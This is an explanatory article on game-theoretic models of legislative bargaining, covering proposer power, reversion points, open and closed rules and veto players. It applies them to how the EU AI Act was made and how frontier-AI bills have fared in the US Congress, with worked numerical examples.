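# Legislative Bargaining Models and the Making of AI Law

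## What do legislative bargaining models describe?

Legislative bargaining models use game theory to describe how a law's content and timing depend on the rules for who may propose a text, how many votes it needs, and which law applies if legislators reach no agreement. The field grew from two papers. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed votes on a single policy, such as a level of public spending, when one agenda setter controls the text. In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn analysed a legislature that divides a fixed sum among its members, with a randomly chosen proposer in each round. Theorists have since added players with unequal voting weights or unequal patience, policies on a scale, public goods and counterproposals. *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining* (Eraslan and Evdokimov, 2019) surveys these extensions.

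In the European Union, companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have had binding duties since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The United States Congress has passed no comparable law, although most of the leading developers are American and members of both parties have drafted one. Public opinion and lobbying may explain part of the difference. Bargaining theorists also look for an explanation in procedure, because two legislatures whose members want much the same thing can still end up with different laws if their procedures differ.

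"Binding frontier-AI rules" are legal duties, backed by penalties, on the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 shows what such rules could contain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan, hire licensed independent auditors every six months, and disclose before each release which risks they had assessed. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that followed in July, also includes a duty to report safety incidents, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

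Voluntary commitments can cover much the same ground as statutory rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. European governments have argued over whether to choose commitments or statutory rules. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for a code of conduct instead of statutory rules for foundation models (an earlier name for general-purpose models). The practical difference is enforcement, since no regulator can fine a company for leaving a voluntary arrangement.

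### A committee of three

Suppose that three legislators have to decide how strict a frontier-AI law should be, on a scale where 0 means no duties and 10 means a ban on training new models. Call them Low, Middle and High. They are the players, and each has an ideal point, the policy that he or she likes best: 2 for Low, 5 for Middle and 8 for High. A legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the law and that ideal point, the form that the economist Francesco Squintani uses in *Models of Elections*, his lecture notes at the University of Warwick. (The numbers here are invented.)

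In the simplest game, High is the proposer, the person entitled to put a text to the vote, and the others can only accept or reject it. The voting rule is a simple majority, so two votes pass a law. The reversion point, the law that applies if the proposal fails, is 0. High proposes 8. Low votes no. Middle votes yes, because Middle would lose 25 with no law and only 9 with a law at 8. The committee therefore adopts High's ideal point.

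If a different member proposes, the law changes even though everyone's preferences stay the same. Low would propose 2 and win, because Middle and High both like 2 better than nothing. Middle would propose 5 and also win. The same committee can thus produce a law at 2, 5 or 8.

The voting rule similarly affects the outcome. Under unanimity, High also needs the vote of Low, who prefers a law to no law only up to a strictness of 4. High therefore proposes 4. Low is indifferent at exactly 4, but theorists usually assume that an indifferent player votes yes. Low has replaced Middle, the pivot under simple majority, as the member whose vote decides whether a proposal gets enough votes to pass. Unanimity also makes all three members veto players, which means the law cannot change without the consent of each.

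If the reversion point rises from 0 to 3, Middle accepts nothing above 7 under majority rule, so High has to settle for 7. Under unanimity nothing passes, because Low wants a law weaker than 3 and the other two want a stronger one. The reversion point is often current law, but not when that law is due to expire. The audit and transparency duties in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. In a negotiation over renewal, the reversion point would be having no such federal duties, even while the duties were still in force.

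Time matters when bargaining can continue after a failed vote. Suppose a rejected proposal leads to a second and final round, in which each member has a one-in-three chance of proposing. The law would then be at 2, 5 or 8 with equal probability. Compared with no law, those outcomes are worth 16, 25 and 16 to Middle, or 19 on average. This average is Middle's continuation value, which is what a player expects to get if the current proposal fails and bargaining continues.

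A benefit that comes a round later is usually worth less, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. In the first round Middle therefore accepts a law of strictness x only if

25 − (x − 5)² ≥ 19δ.

With δ at 0.5, the right-hand side is 9.5, and High's proposal of 8, worth 16 to Middle, passes as before. With δ at 0.9, the right-hand side rises to 17.1, so Middle would vote down a proposal of 8, and High has to come down to about 7.8. The concession is small because Middle can't hope for much from the second round, but Middle gets it only because it loses little by waiting.

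In Baron and Ferejohn's model, legislators divide a sum of 1 rather than choose a point on a policy scale. One member's gain is therefore another's loss, and there is no middle policy to attract a majority. Duties on frontier developers fit the scale better, but some contents of an AI bill look more like a sum to divide, such as the $300 million over three years that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would give to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

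### How the European Union makes a law

Most EU laws, including the AI Act, go through the ordinary legislative procedure. With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, may each amend the proposal. It becomes law only if both agree on the same text (Council of the EU, *The ordinary legislative procedure*), so in the terms of the models both are veto players. The Commission has less power as proposer than High has in the committee of three, because High could forbid amendments and the Commission cannot.

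The Parliament and the Council each first settle a mandate for their negotiators. In the Parliament, a committee adopts a report and decides, by a majority of its members, to open talks; a tenth of all members of the Parliament can demand a vote of the full Parliament on that decision. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 187 such committee mandates in the 2019–2024 term. Members challenged 20 of them, and no challenge succeeded. In the Council, national experts and then the member states' ambassadors prepare a common position, and the country that holds the rotating presidency negotiates for all of them.

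Negotiators from Parliament and the Council meet with the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation on the final text. They work from a four-column document, with a column for each of the three institutions' positions and a fourth for the compromise. Parliament and the Council held 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019–2024 term and concluded 86% of their legislative files at first reading. A Council presidency that cannot reach a deal within its mandate has to go back to the other governments. The presidency did so in April 2026, during the talks on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the AI Act and postponed its obligations for high-risk systems. It asked for flexibility on five topics, including the division of powers between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities (Council of the EU, 2026).

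Both institutions must then approve the agreed text. Members of the Parliament may still table amendments, but Del Monte points out that any amendment they adopted would send the text back for renegotiation with the Council. The last vote therefore comes close to a closed rule, under which members vote on a proposal as it stands. (Under an open rule they can amend it first.)

The Council normally decides by qualified majority. At least 55% of member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. If the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign-policy chief, the share of states required rises to 72%, or 20 states. Blocking a law on population grounds takes at least four states representing more than 35% of the EU's population. If only three states oppose it, the law passes even if the other 24 represent less than 65% of the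 population, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Any 13 states can also block a law, whatever their population, because only 14 remain in favour. An abstention counts as a vote against.

The legislative process for the AI Act took about three years. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the Council settled its general approach in December 2022, the Parliament confirmed its position in June 2023, and the member states approved the final text in February 2024. The Parliament approved it in March. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Institutional Context* records that telecommunications ministers handled the file in the Council, and that the civil liberties and internal market committees led in the Parliament. The governments acted unanimously in both December 2022 and February 2024, although they needed only a qualified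 majority. Negotiators may therefore build a larger coalition than the formal threshold requires.

### How Congress makes a law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so the right to introduce one confers little power. A bill first goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, whose chair can let it die without a hearing. A broad bill may face several such committees. The 269-page Obernolte–Trahan draft would have gone to as many as eight in the House, so its authors split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but Saxena found in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

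A simple majority can pass a bill on the House floor. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but its rules let senators prolong debate, and ending debate on most legislation takes 60 votes. Forty-one senators can therefore stop a bill that the other 59 support. Both chambers must pass the same text, which then goes to the president. If the president vetoes it, the bill becomes law only if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber override the veto.

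In the simplest version of Romer and Rosenthal's game, a legislature proposes a policy and an executive can veto it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) restates the game with the status quo at 0. An executive with an ideal point of 3 would accept any policy up to 6, so a legislature that wanted 8 would have to settle for 6. The American override loosens this limit, but only if two-thirds of both chambers would vote to override the veto.

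Budget reconciliation is the main way around the 60-vote requirement. It is a special procedure that limits Senate debate on bills about taxes, spending and debt, so a simple majority can pass them. But senators can object to provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. Congress could probably use reconciliation to fund an AI safety office, but probably not to create a duty to publish a safety plan.

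*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections. If all 56 senators vote together from January 2027, they can pass a reconciliation bill on their own, but they will be four votes short of ending debate on an ordinary bill and, when every senator votes, eleven short of overriding a veto.

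California, New York and Illinois already have their own frontier safety laws, so a member of Congress weighing a federal bill has to compare it with those laws rather than with no regulation. For a developer in California, the reversion point, or the policy that applies if Congress passes nothing, is the state statute.

### Published work on AI legislation

Ten searches in late 2026, five in a preprint archive and five on the open web, found no published work that applies a formal model of legislative bargaining to an AI law. The searches did not cover American research on pivotal politics, which studies which members' votes are decisive in Congress, so such a paper may well exist. Several works come close but fall short in different ways.

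The closest in method is *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which contains a bargaining game solved by backward induction, from the last move to the first. Its players are two AI developers, a "generalist" who builds a base model and a specialist who adapts it, and each faces a minimum safety level set by law. The generalist may switch to meeting only the legal minimum even when that minimum is below the safety level it would have chosen without regulation, so a weak law could be worse than none. This result gives a reason to doubt the assumption, implied by a simple strictness scale, that a legislator who cares about safety always gains from a small step up from 0. But the game takes the law as given and doesn't model how legislators arrive at it.

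Other researchers have used language models to simulate legislators. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three representatives, each told to maximise its own constituency's payoff, vote on an agenda setter's single final offer under majority rule or unanimity, with a fallback if the offer fails. This setup has nearly all the parts of the committee of three, but the plans on the table are not AI laws. The agents in *NomicLaw* (2025) do propose and vote on rules for four dilemmas in AI governance, but they have no policy preferences, only a reward of 10 points for a winning proposal and 5 for a tie, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out much of real legislative procedure. A third simulation, *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), includes the AI Act among the votes it tries to predict, but it starts from the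 text put to the vote, after the bargaining over that text has ended.

Research on actual AI laws is mostly historical or statistical. Palmiotto's *The AI Act Roller Coaster* traces the Act's fundamental-rights provisions through the negotiations and concludes that the Parliament won stronger safeguards in general, while the Council had the most influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. A bargaining model should be able to reproduce this pattern. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* relates state laws and roll-call votes to economic and political conditions, and finds, for instance, that states with rising unemployment and inflation made less AI policy. Such correlations help to locate legislators' preferences, but they do not show which proposals those legislators would have passed.

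*Trade Policy Making in a Model of Legislative Bargaining* is an example of a full application of these models. Celik, Karabay and McLaren start from an economy whose industries cluster in particular electoral districts, give each district a legislator, and let the legislators bargain by Baron and Ferejohn's rules. One of their findings is that bargaining can leave every participant worse off. They can derive the legislators' preferences from economic theory because a tariff has a calculable effect on a district's income. Nobody has an equally good way to calculate what a senator or a government gains from a stricter audit rule. Anyone who applies the models to the AI Act or to a bill in Congress therefore has to use mandates, votes and public statements to judge where each player belongs on the scale. These judgements can matter a great deal. In the committee of three, where the fallback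 is no law, moving Low's ideal point from 2 to 3 raises the strictest law that can pass unanimously from 4 to 6.

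## How much does the right to propose gain the proposer?

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) gives the standard answer for a legislature that divides a fixed sum. If a simple majority decides and nobody can amend the proposal, the proposer keeps more than half of the sum. Experiments and data on coalition governments also point to an advantage for the proposer, but usually a smaller one.

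### The closed-rule result

A legislature of n members, with n odd, has a sum of 1 to divide. In each round, a lottery picks the proposer, and each member has a 1/n chance. The proposer names a division, and the members vote on it without amending it. If a majority accepts, the game ends. If not, a new round starts, and the sum is worth only δ times as much as before. Members care only about their own share.

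To win, the proposer has to pay for votes, and the price of a vote depends on what its owner could expect from another round. All members have the same prospects before a draw, and together they can expect the whole sum, so each has a continuation value of 1/n. Because that value comes one round later, it is worth δ/n now. A member therefore accepts any offer of δ/n or more. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides his or her own, buys them at that price, offers the other members nothing, and keeps

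1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

With five members and δ = 1, the proposer keeps 0.6, two partners get 0.2 each, and two members get nothing. Partners accept a third of the proposer's share because they would expect no more from voting no. A partner who votes no has a 20% chance of proposing in the next round and getting 0.6, a 40% chance of being a partner again and getting 0.2, and a 40% chance of getting nothing, for an expected value of 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2. Impatient partners accept less, so at δ = 0.8 they get 0.16 each and the proposer keeps 0.68.

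Baron and Ferejohn used a lottery to choose proposers as a benchmark because it gives every member the same proposal power. Real legislatures do not choose proposers by lot. At the other extreme, one member proposes in every round. Under majority rule, the other members could then expect only more offers from the same person, so the share needed to win a vote would fall to zero. The European Commission lacks this power because the Parliament and the Council can amend its proposals.

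### Larger chambers and higher thresholds

If a proposal needs q votes, the proposer has to buy q − 1 of them and keeps

1 − δ(q − 1)/n.

With δ = 1, the proposer in a 100-member chamber keeps a share of 0.50 when 51 votes are enough and 0.41 when 60 are needed. In a 27-member body, the proposer keeps 13/27 (about 0.48) if 15 votes are enough, but only 1/27 under unanimity, the same as everyone else. The chamber sizes and vote thresholds match those of the US Senate and the Council of the EU, but the shares are calculated from the formula and are not estimates for either body, because the Senate does not choose proposers at random and the Council's qualified majority also includes a population test.

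Unanimity removes the proposer's advantage entirely only if members are indifferent to delay (δ = 1). The proposer's share exceeds each partner's by 1 − δq/n, which becomes 1 − δ when all n votes are necessary. In the body of 27 with δ = 0.9, the proposer would keep 0.133 and the others would get 0.033 each, a fourfold difference due entirely to impatience.

Summaries of the model disagree about what happens as a legislature grows. Squintani writes that the proposer's payoff rises with the number of members because each vote gets cheaper. *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) states that the proposer's share falls. Under the formula, the share does fall, but the proposer's lead over each partner rises, as these values for simple majority rule and δ = 1 show.

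| Members | Proposer's share | Each partner's share | Proposer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 51 | 0.510 | 0.020 | 0.490 |
| 101 | 0.505 | 0.010 | 0.495 |

As the chamber grows, the proposer can win each vote with a smaller share but needs more votes, so the total given away rises from a third of the sum towards a half.

### Why theorists assume stationary strategies

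All of this assumes that strategies are stationary, meaning that members propose and vote the same way whenever they face the same situation, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Without that assumption, the model predicts almost nothing. According to Squintani, any division of the sum can then be an equilibrium if there are at least five members and δ is above (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)). This threshold is 0.875 for five members and 0.515 for 101, so in a large chamber the result holds even if members are not very patient.

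Among five patient members, threats of punishment can sustain any division of the money, even one that gives everything to a single member who is not the proposer. If all five expect that division and the proposer offers a different one, a majority votes it down, and the next proposer gives the first proposer nothing and shares the money among the members who voted no. Anyone who fails to carry out the punishment becomes the next target, so nobody gains by departing from the expected division.

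Baron and Ferejohn defended stationarity by arguing that strategies that punish past behaviour are too complex, since members must keep track of who offended whom and agree on the penalty. This is plausible for a single vote in a large chamber, but less obviously right for negotiators who meet every few weeks and remember the last meeting. Experimenters have since tested whether people ignore the past.

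### When members can amend

Under the open rule, a second member, chosen at random, can either endorse the proposal, which brings it to a vote, or offer an amendment. If there is an amendment, members choose between the two texts, and the winner goes into the next round, where another member can endorse or amend it. Everyone loses a fraction of the sum with each extra round. The proposer therefore has to worry about who gets the floor next. The backers of a moratorium on state AI laws faced this danger in 2025, when senators amended a budget bill to remove the moratorium.

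Squintani works through the case of three members under an open rule. If they are patient, the proposer makes an offer to one of the others and hopes that this member gets the floor next. At δ = 1 the proposer claims 0.6 and offers 0.4, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 under the closed rule. Half the time the excluded member gets the floor instead and replaces the proposal, so the right to go first is worth only 0.4 on average. If δ is below about 0.73, the proposer prefers to offer shares to both of the others so that neither replaces the proposal. At δ = 0.5 the proposer keeps 0.5 and gives the others 0.25 each, whereas under a closed rule the proposer would keep 0.83.

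Baron and Ferejohn concluded that open rules produce more equal divisions but cause some delay. They thought that if members were patient, the proposer would satisfy half of the others, so each proposal would have an even chance of endorsement and the expected delay would be one round.

Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, found a gap in this argument. Baron and Ferejohn had assumed that a member who would vote for a proposal would also endorse it. But a member with the floor can do better by amending the proposal and becoming the proposer. Once somebody else has endorsed the proposal, the same member must choose between the offer and a new draw for proposer, in which he or she will probably not be picked. A modest offer may therefore win a member's vote but not an endorsement.

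The proposer can exploit the difference by giving the larger share to a few possible endorsers and the smaller share to the rest of the majority. For 51 very patient members, Britz and Gersbach calculate that the proposer keeps 0.269, gives 0.054 to each of seven endorsers and 0.020 to each of 18 other voters, and leaves 25 members with nothing. If all 25 partners had to be willing to endorse, their formulas would leave the proposer with only about 0.06. Relying on fewer endorsers also causes delay. Only seven of the 50 other members would endorse the proposal, so it has a 14% chance of reaching a vote in any round, and the expected delay is about six rounds, compared with one if all 25 partners would endorse. The number of endorsers grows roughly with the square root of the number of members, so delays are longer in larger chambers. The original prediction of how many members endorse still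 holds for chambers of seven or fewer very patient members.

Even after the correction, the open rule divides the sum more equally than the closed rule, which would give the proposer 0.51 in the same chamber. But the open rule can still leave everybody worse off. At δ = 0.5, delay destroys two-thirds of the sum's expected value, and the average member who isn't the first proposer expects 0.0047 under the open rule, compared with 0.0049 under the closed one. Britz and Gersbach examine one tractable family of equilibria and do not rule out others, so the exact figures are less reliable than the reason for the delay. They suggest letting a small, representative committee bargain under an open rule, then putting its text to the full chamber under a closed one. EU lawmaking already works somewhat like this, with amendments in committee and a final vote that is nearly take-it-or-leave-it.

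### Laboratory tests

Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in their own *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested both rules on students in Pittsburgh. Groups of five divided $25 in each of up to 15 games, and each extra round cut the remaining money by a fifth. Subjects got new identity numbers for every game so nobody could build a reputation. Four groups played under the closed rule and four under the open rule. In the stationary equilibrium for the closed rule, the proposer would take $17 and pay two partners $4 each.

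Behaviour differed under the two rules, largely as the theory predicts. Under the closed rule, groups accepted 53 of 55 opening proposals. By the last five games, 65% of closed-rule proposals gave two members next to nothing, compared with 4% under the open rule. Closed-rule proposers were by then claiming $9 to $10 for themselves, compared with $6 to $7 under the open rule. About a quarter of open-rule games went past the first round. The model predicted half, but fewer members had a reason to amend because open-rule proposers seldom left out two members.

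Even under the closed rule, proposers took little more than half of the $17 predicted in equilibrium, partly because voters turned down low offers. Subjects rejected every first-round offer below $4 and accepted 113 of 118 offers of $5 or more. Since $5 is an equal share of $25, Fréchette and colleagues suggest that voters used it as a rule of thumb for a fair offer instead of calculating a continuation value. Voters applied this standard only to their own share, and those who got their $5 readily voted for proposals that gave two others nothing.

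A second experiment ran for 25 games and added a graduate student who, unknown to the other subjects, followed a program of increasingly greedy proposals. The subjects' own claims rose to an average of about $12 in the last three games. When the graduate student offered partners only about $4, none of them accepted. When the offer was $5 to each of two partners, leaving $15 for the proposer, it passed all three times, yet none of the subjects tried it. Partners' resistance seems to account for the first $2 of the shortfall, and the proposers' own caution for most of the rest. An experienced politician might be less cautious, but students playing for a few dollars without advisers are weak evidence on that question.

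Baranski and Morton pooled the comparable treatments from experiments through 2018. The formula implies that proposers should claim less when their partners are more patient, but in the pooled data their claims hardly varied with the discount factor, which measures patience. The 2020 working paper finds little support for the theory's prediction of the proposer's share. The journal version, Baranski and Morton (2021), under the same title, puts more emphasis on the theory's qualitative success. Bare-majority coalitions were the most common outcome, proposers asked for more than they gave others, and most groups settled in the first round. These conclusions are compatible because the model correctly predicts that proposers have an advantage but overstates its size.

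The pooled data also show that bargaining is not stationary. After a proposal failed, subjects who had disliked their offer retaliated in later rounds against the proposer and, to a lesser extent, against those who had supported the proposal. A proposer who expects this has a reason to ask for less. Experience and conversation, however, brought play closer to the equilibrium. In one study that Baranski and Morton review, Agranov and Tergiman let subjects exchange written messages before proposals, and proposers then took nearly as much as the theory predicts. Legislators talk to each other all the time, so experiments that bar communication probably understate what a proposer can get.

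### Who gets the ministries?

Coalition governments provide evidence from real politicians. The parties divide a countable set of ministries, and the party that leads the negotiations, called the formateur, most resembles a proposer. Researchers have repeatedly found that each party's share of the ministries is close to its share of the coalition's legislative seats, and that the formateur gets little or nothing extra. This seems to count against Baron and Ferejohn's model. The pattern is known as Gamson's law, after the sociologist William Gamson, who proposed the idea in 1961.

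*Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues, 2003) replied that seats are the wrong measure of bargaining strength. Suppose that four parties have 6, 5, 5 and 1 seats. Any two of the three larger parties have a majority, and the smallest party never determines whether a coalition has one. The parties' voting weights, which reflect the coalitions they can form, are therefore 1, 1, 1 and 0. A study that uses seats will wrongly treat the first party as stronger than the second, and may attribute part of a formateur's bonus to its size.

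Using voting weights for 14 countries between 1946 and 2001, Ansolabehere and colleagues found that the formateur received a bonus of about 15 percentage points in its share of cabinet posts, or roughly two ministries in a typical cabinet of 15. If the prime minister's post counts as three ministries, the bonus is 25 points. Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts a bonus of about 45 points. The model is more accurate about the coalition partners. It predicts that a partner's share of the posts will equal its share of the whole parliament's voting weight, a ratio of 1. The estimated ratios were 1.12 and 0.98, depending on how much the prime minister's post counted.

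The model's predictions came closest to the data in the 36 parliaments where three parties had equal weights. The model gives the formateur two-thirds of the posts there, and the actual average was 63%. Ansolabehere and colleagues count this as evidence against Gamson's law, which on their reading predicts an even split. But the law is normally stated in terms of seat shares, and the largest party in these parliaments held 44% of the seats on average. Seat shares would give that party 53% of the posts if its partner held 39% of the seats, and 79% if its partner held 12%. The actual average falls between the two, so it isn't enough on its own to decide between the model and the law. The broader evidence is also mixed. When Ansolabehere and colleagues repeated the older method, which counts seats as a share of the government's total, the formateur's bonus vanished unless they gave the prime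 minister's post extra value.

In the laboratory, experimenters can separate seats from real bargaining strength. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005) gave three voting blocs different numbers of votes but let any two form a majority. According to Baranski and Morton's review, the stationary equilibrium predicted the results better than Gamson's law did.

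Timing also explains part of the apparent conflict between proportional shares and a proposer's bonus. Cutler et al. (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi party systems*, describe two predictions from the same model, that expected payoffs are proportional to voting weight and that the formateur gets far more than its weight. The first applies before anyone knows who will propose, when three equal parties each expect one-third. After the draw, the proposer gets two-thirds, its partner one-third, and the remaining party nothing.

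Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting*, proved the proportional result for members with unequal weights. A proposer can replace one member who has two votes with two members who have one vote each, so competition among proposers leads them to offer the same amount for every vote. The exception is that members with very little weight can expect more than a proportional share if they are as likely to propose as everyone else, solely because of what they gain when they propose. Snyder and colleagues suggested, based on the proportional result, that population-based voting weights in the EU's Council would treat citizens equally. The present qualified majority counts states and population separately, so their result does not show who is favoured now.

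### What can an AI law divide?

The model applies to benefits that a majority can give to some members and withhold from others. No published study has sorted the contents of an AI law in this way, but some provisions clearly fit better than others. Money fits most easily, since Congress could spread grants and testing centres across states, and a committee chair who writes the bill could favour his or her own. Enforcement powers are also close to a fixed sum, because national authorities do not handle the cases that the Commission's AI Office takes. The governments that negotiated the Digital Omnibus on AI argued over how to divide these powers.

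Exemptions only partly resemble shares of a budget. A legislature can grant one to a particular industry or to police forces, and a proposer can use it to win a vote. But an exemption does not use up a budget, so the proposer need not take it away from anybody else. It may instead harm people outside the bargain, who lose the protection that the rule would have given them.

The strictness of a law's main duties cannot be divided among members at all. If a law requires every developer above a certain revenue to publish a safety plan, members who opposed the rule get the same rule as those who wanted it. Bargaining over these duties therefore looks more like bargaining in the committee of three.

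Most AI bills combine the two kinds of provision, and a senator known to want a safety law badly can end up with a weaker one than a more reluctant colleague would have demanded. *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman 2007) models a legislature that divides one budget between local benefits and a public good. It finds that when a proposer's partners strongly value the public good, the proposer can provide less of it and keep more local benefits. As an invented example, suppose a senator will vote for any bill worth at least 12 points to her. If she values each million dollars of public safety testing at one point, the bill must contain $12 million of it. If she values it at two points, $6 million is enough, and the proposer can spend the other $6 million on local benefits for the proposer's own state. In the full model, she also demands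 more when she expects more from a later round, so a stronger taste for the public good does not always reduce the amount provided.

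## How does the outcome without a deal limit what can pass?

When the same rule applies to every member, the proposer needs a text that the pivot likes at least as much as the reversion point. The worse the pivot would fare without a deal, the more the proposer can ask for. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed this idea in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* to explain local votes on public spending, such as school budgets.

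### The agenda-setter model

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an agency makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's budget. The voter in the middle can't hold out for her favourite budget because nobody will propose it. Romer and Rosenthal mostly assume that the agency wants as much money as possible, but they show that little changes if it has an ideal level of spending and wants no more than that. That version also suits bargaining over how strict a law should be.

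The result depends on the pivot's ideal point m, the proposer's ideal point s and the reversion point r, all placed on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 10. The pivot accepts any text at least as close to m as r is, and the proposer picks the acceptable text nearest to s. Here are four invented cases with m = 5.

| Reversion point (r) | Proposer's ideal point (s) | Pivot accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
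| 2 | 9 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 to 8 | 2 (no proposal) |
| 9 | 3 | 1 to 9 | 3 |

In the first case, the law moves from 2 to 8, but the pivot gains nothing because both are three points from 5. In the second, the existing rules are stricter but the new law is weaker, because a pivot who already has a tolerable law can reject more proposals. A modest first law can therefore make a strict second one harder to pass.

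The proposer in the third case wants weaker rules than the current 2, but the pivot would reject them, so the proposer leaves the law alone. With these ideal points, the gridlock interval runs from 1 to 5. In the last case, the pivot dislikes the reversion point so much that the proposer can pass exactly what it wants, which is 3. A deadline can create this situation if strict duties will apply unless legislators act, as the AI Act's high-risk duties would have done in August 2026.

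Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for any budget above a statutory amount. The state calculated that amount from the district's spending in 1916, plus 6% a year. In many districts, the statutory amount was so low that a "no" vote left them with nothing. If the model is right, those districts should spend more than similar districts with a high statutory amount. If competition between proposals instead produced the median voter's preferred budget, the 1916 figure would not affect spending.

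Romer and Rosenthal also warned about sunset laws, which make programmes expire unless legislators renew them. Congress was then considering a bill to review federal programmes every five years from a base of zero. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal thought the bill could help an agency that controlled the proposal, because few members would let an important programme lapse.

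The same reasoning applies to the three-year sunset in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Suppose the draft's duties stand at 4 and the pivot is at 5. If the duties continued by default, a proposer at 9 could raise them only to 6, and a proposer at 1 could not weaken them. If they lapse to 0, the proposer at 9 can get 9 and the proposer at 1 can get 1. A sunset clause therefore makes it matter much more who writes the renewal bill.

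### Later rounds and later laws

Romer and Rosenthal analysed a single vote. *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making* (Banks and Duggan, 2003) lets bargaining continue after a rejection, with the current law in force in the meantime. The result is the same as with a single vote, however patient the members are, if the same person always proposes, the policy lies on one scale, and losses are quadratic. A pivot who rejects a proposal of 8 keeps the current law for a round and then faces 8 again, so she gains nothing by waiting.

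Patience does matter if a lottery picks a new proposer each round. Take the committee of three from earlier, with ideal points of 2, 5 and 8, and let the current law be 2. In a single vote, High would get 8 and Low would keep the law at 2. If bargaining can continue and δ is 0.9, Banks and Duggan's formula puts the two outer members' proposals at a distance from Middle's ideal point of

3 × √[(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ/3)] = 1.5.

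High therefore proposes 6.5 and Low proposes 3.5. Low compromises even though the current law is Low's ideal point, because Middle or High would probably replace that law in a later round.

Bargaining in these models stops once a law passes. Anesi and Duggan (2016) point out that most legislatures can change a law after passing it, so today's law becomes the reversion point for the next negotiation. Squintani outlines David Baron's two-period model of this kind, in which members with extreme views make more moderate proposals.

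To see why, suppose the committee of three has no law yet, Low proposes first, and a lottery picks the proposer for a second and final vote. If Low cared only about the first vote, Low would propose 2. But a law at 2 would allow High, if picked next, to move it to 8. If the results of both votes matter equally, Low's best proposal is 3.2, which would limit High to 6.8. A legislator who expects to lose control of the agenda therefore has a reason to pass a moderate law first.

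### Several issues at once

An AI bill also has to settle who enforces the rules and whether state laws stay in force. When the options fall on a single scale, the median member's preferred policy beats every alternative in a majority vote. With two or more issues, there is usually no such policy, and for any package proposed, some majority prefers a different one.

Banks and Duggan model bargaining in which the current law stays in place until members agree on a change. They find that if members dislike risk, delay almost never occurs in equilibrium under majority rule, because a majority can nearly always find a change it prefers to the current law. Under unanimity, the current law stays in place indefinitely if every possible change would hurt someone.

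A permanent proposer can also gain much more power when bargaining covers several issues. *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (Duggan and Ma 2017) studies a game in which the same person proposes until something passes. A member who rejects a poor package may find that the next one wins over a different majority and is even worse for her, so she may accept a package she likes less than the current law. With three or more issues and majority voting, the outcome typically approaches the proposer's ideal point as the other members become very patient. This requires a proposer whom nobody can replace and whose proposals nobody can amend. Neither the European Commission nor a committee chair in Congress has that much control, so the finding is best read as an upper limit on a proposer's power.

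A ban on amendments is also weak evidence of a powerful proposer. In the model in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks, 1999), a committee writes a bill, and the full legislature then decides by majority vote whether to allow amendments. When there is more than one issue, the legislature almost always bans them. Yet the final law can be almost identical to the one it would have passed with amendments allowed. If Congress voted on an AI bill without allowing amendments, that would not prove that the committee had imposed its own preferences.

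### Adding veto players

The models so far require a proposal to win the support of one pivot, but in the EU and the United States it needs the consent of several institutions. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compares political systems by their veto players, the actors who must agree to a change in policy. He argues that change gets harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views, and more united internally. Unity matters because a divided chamber can form many different majorities, and one of them may accept a change that a united chamber would reject.

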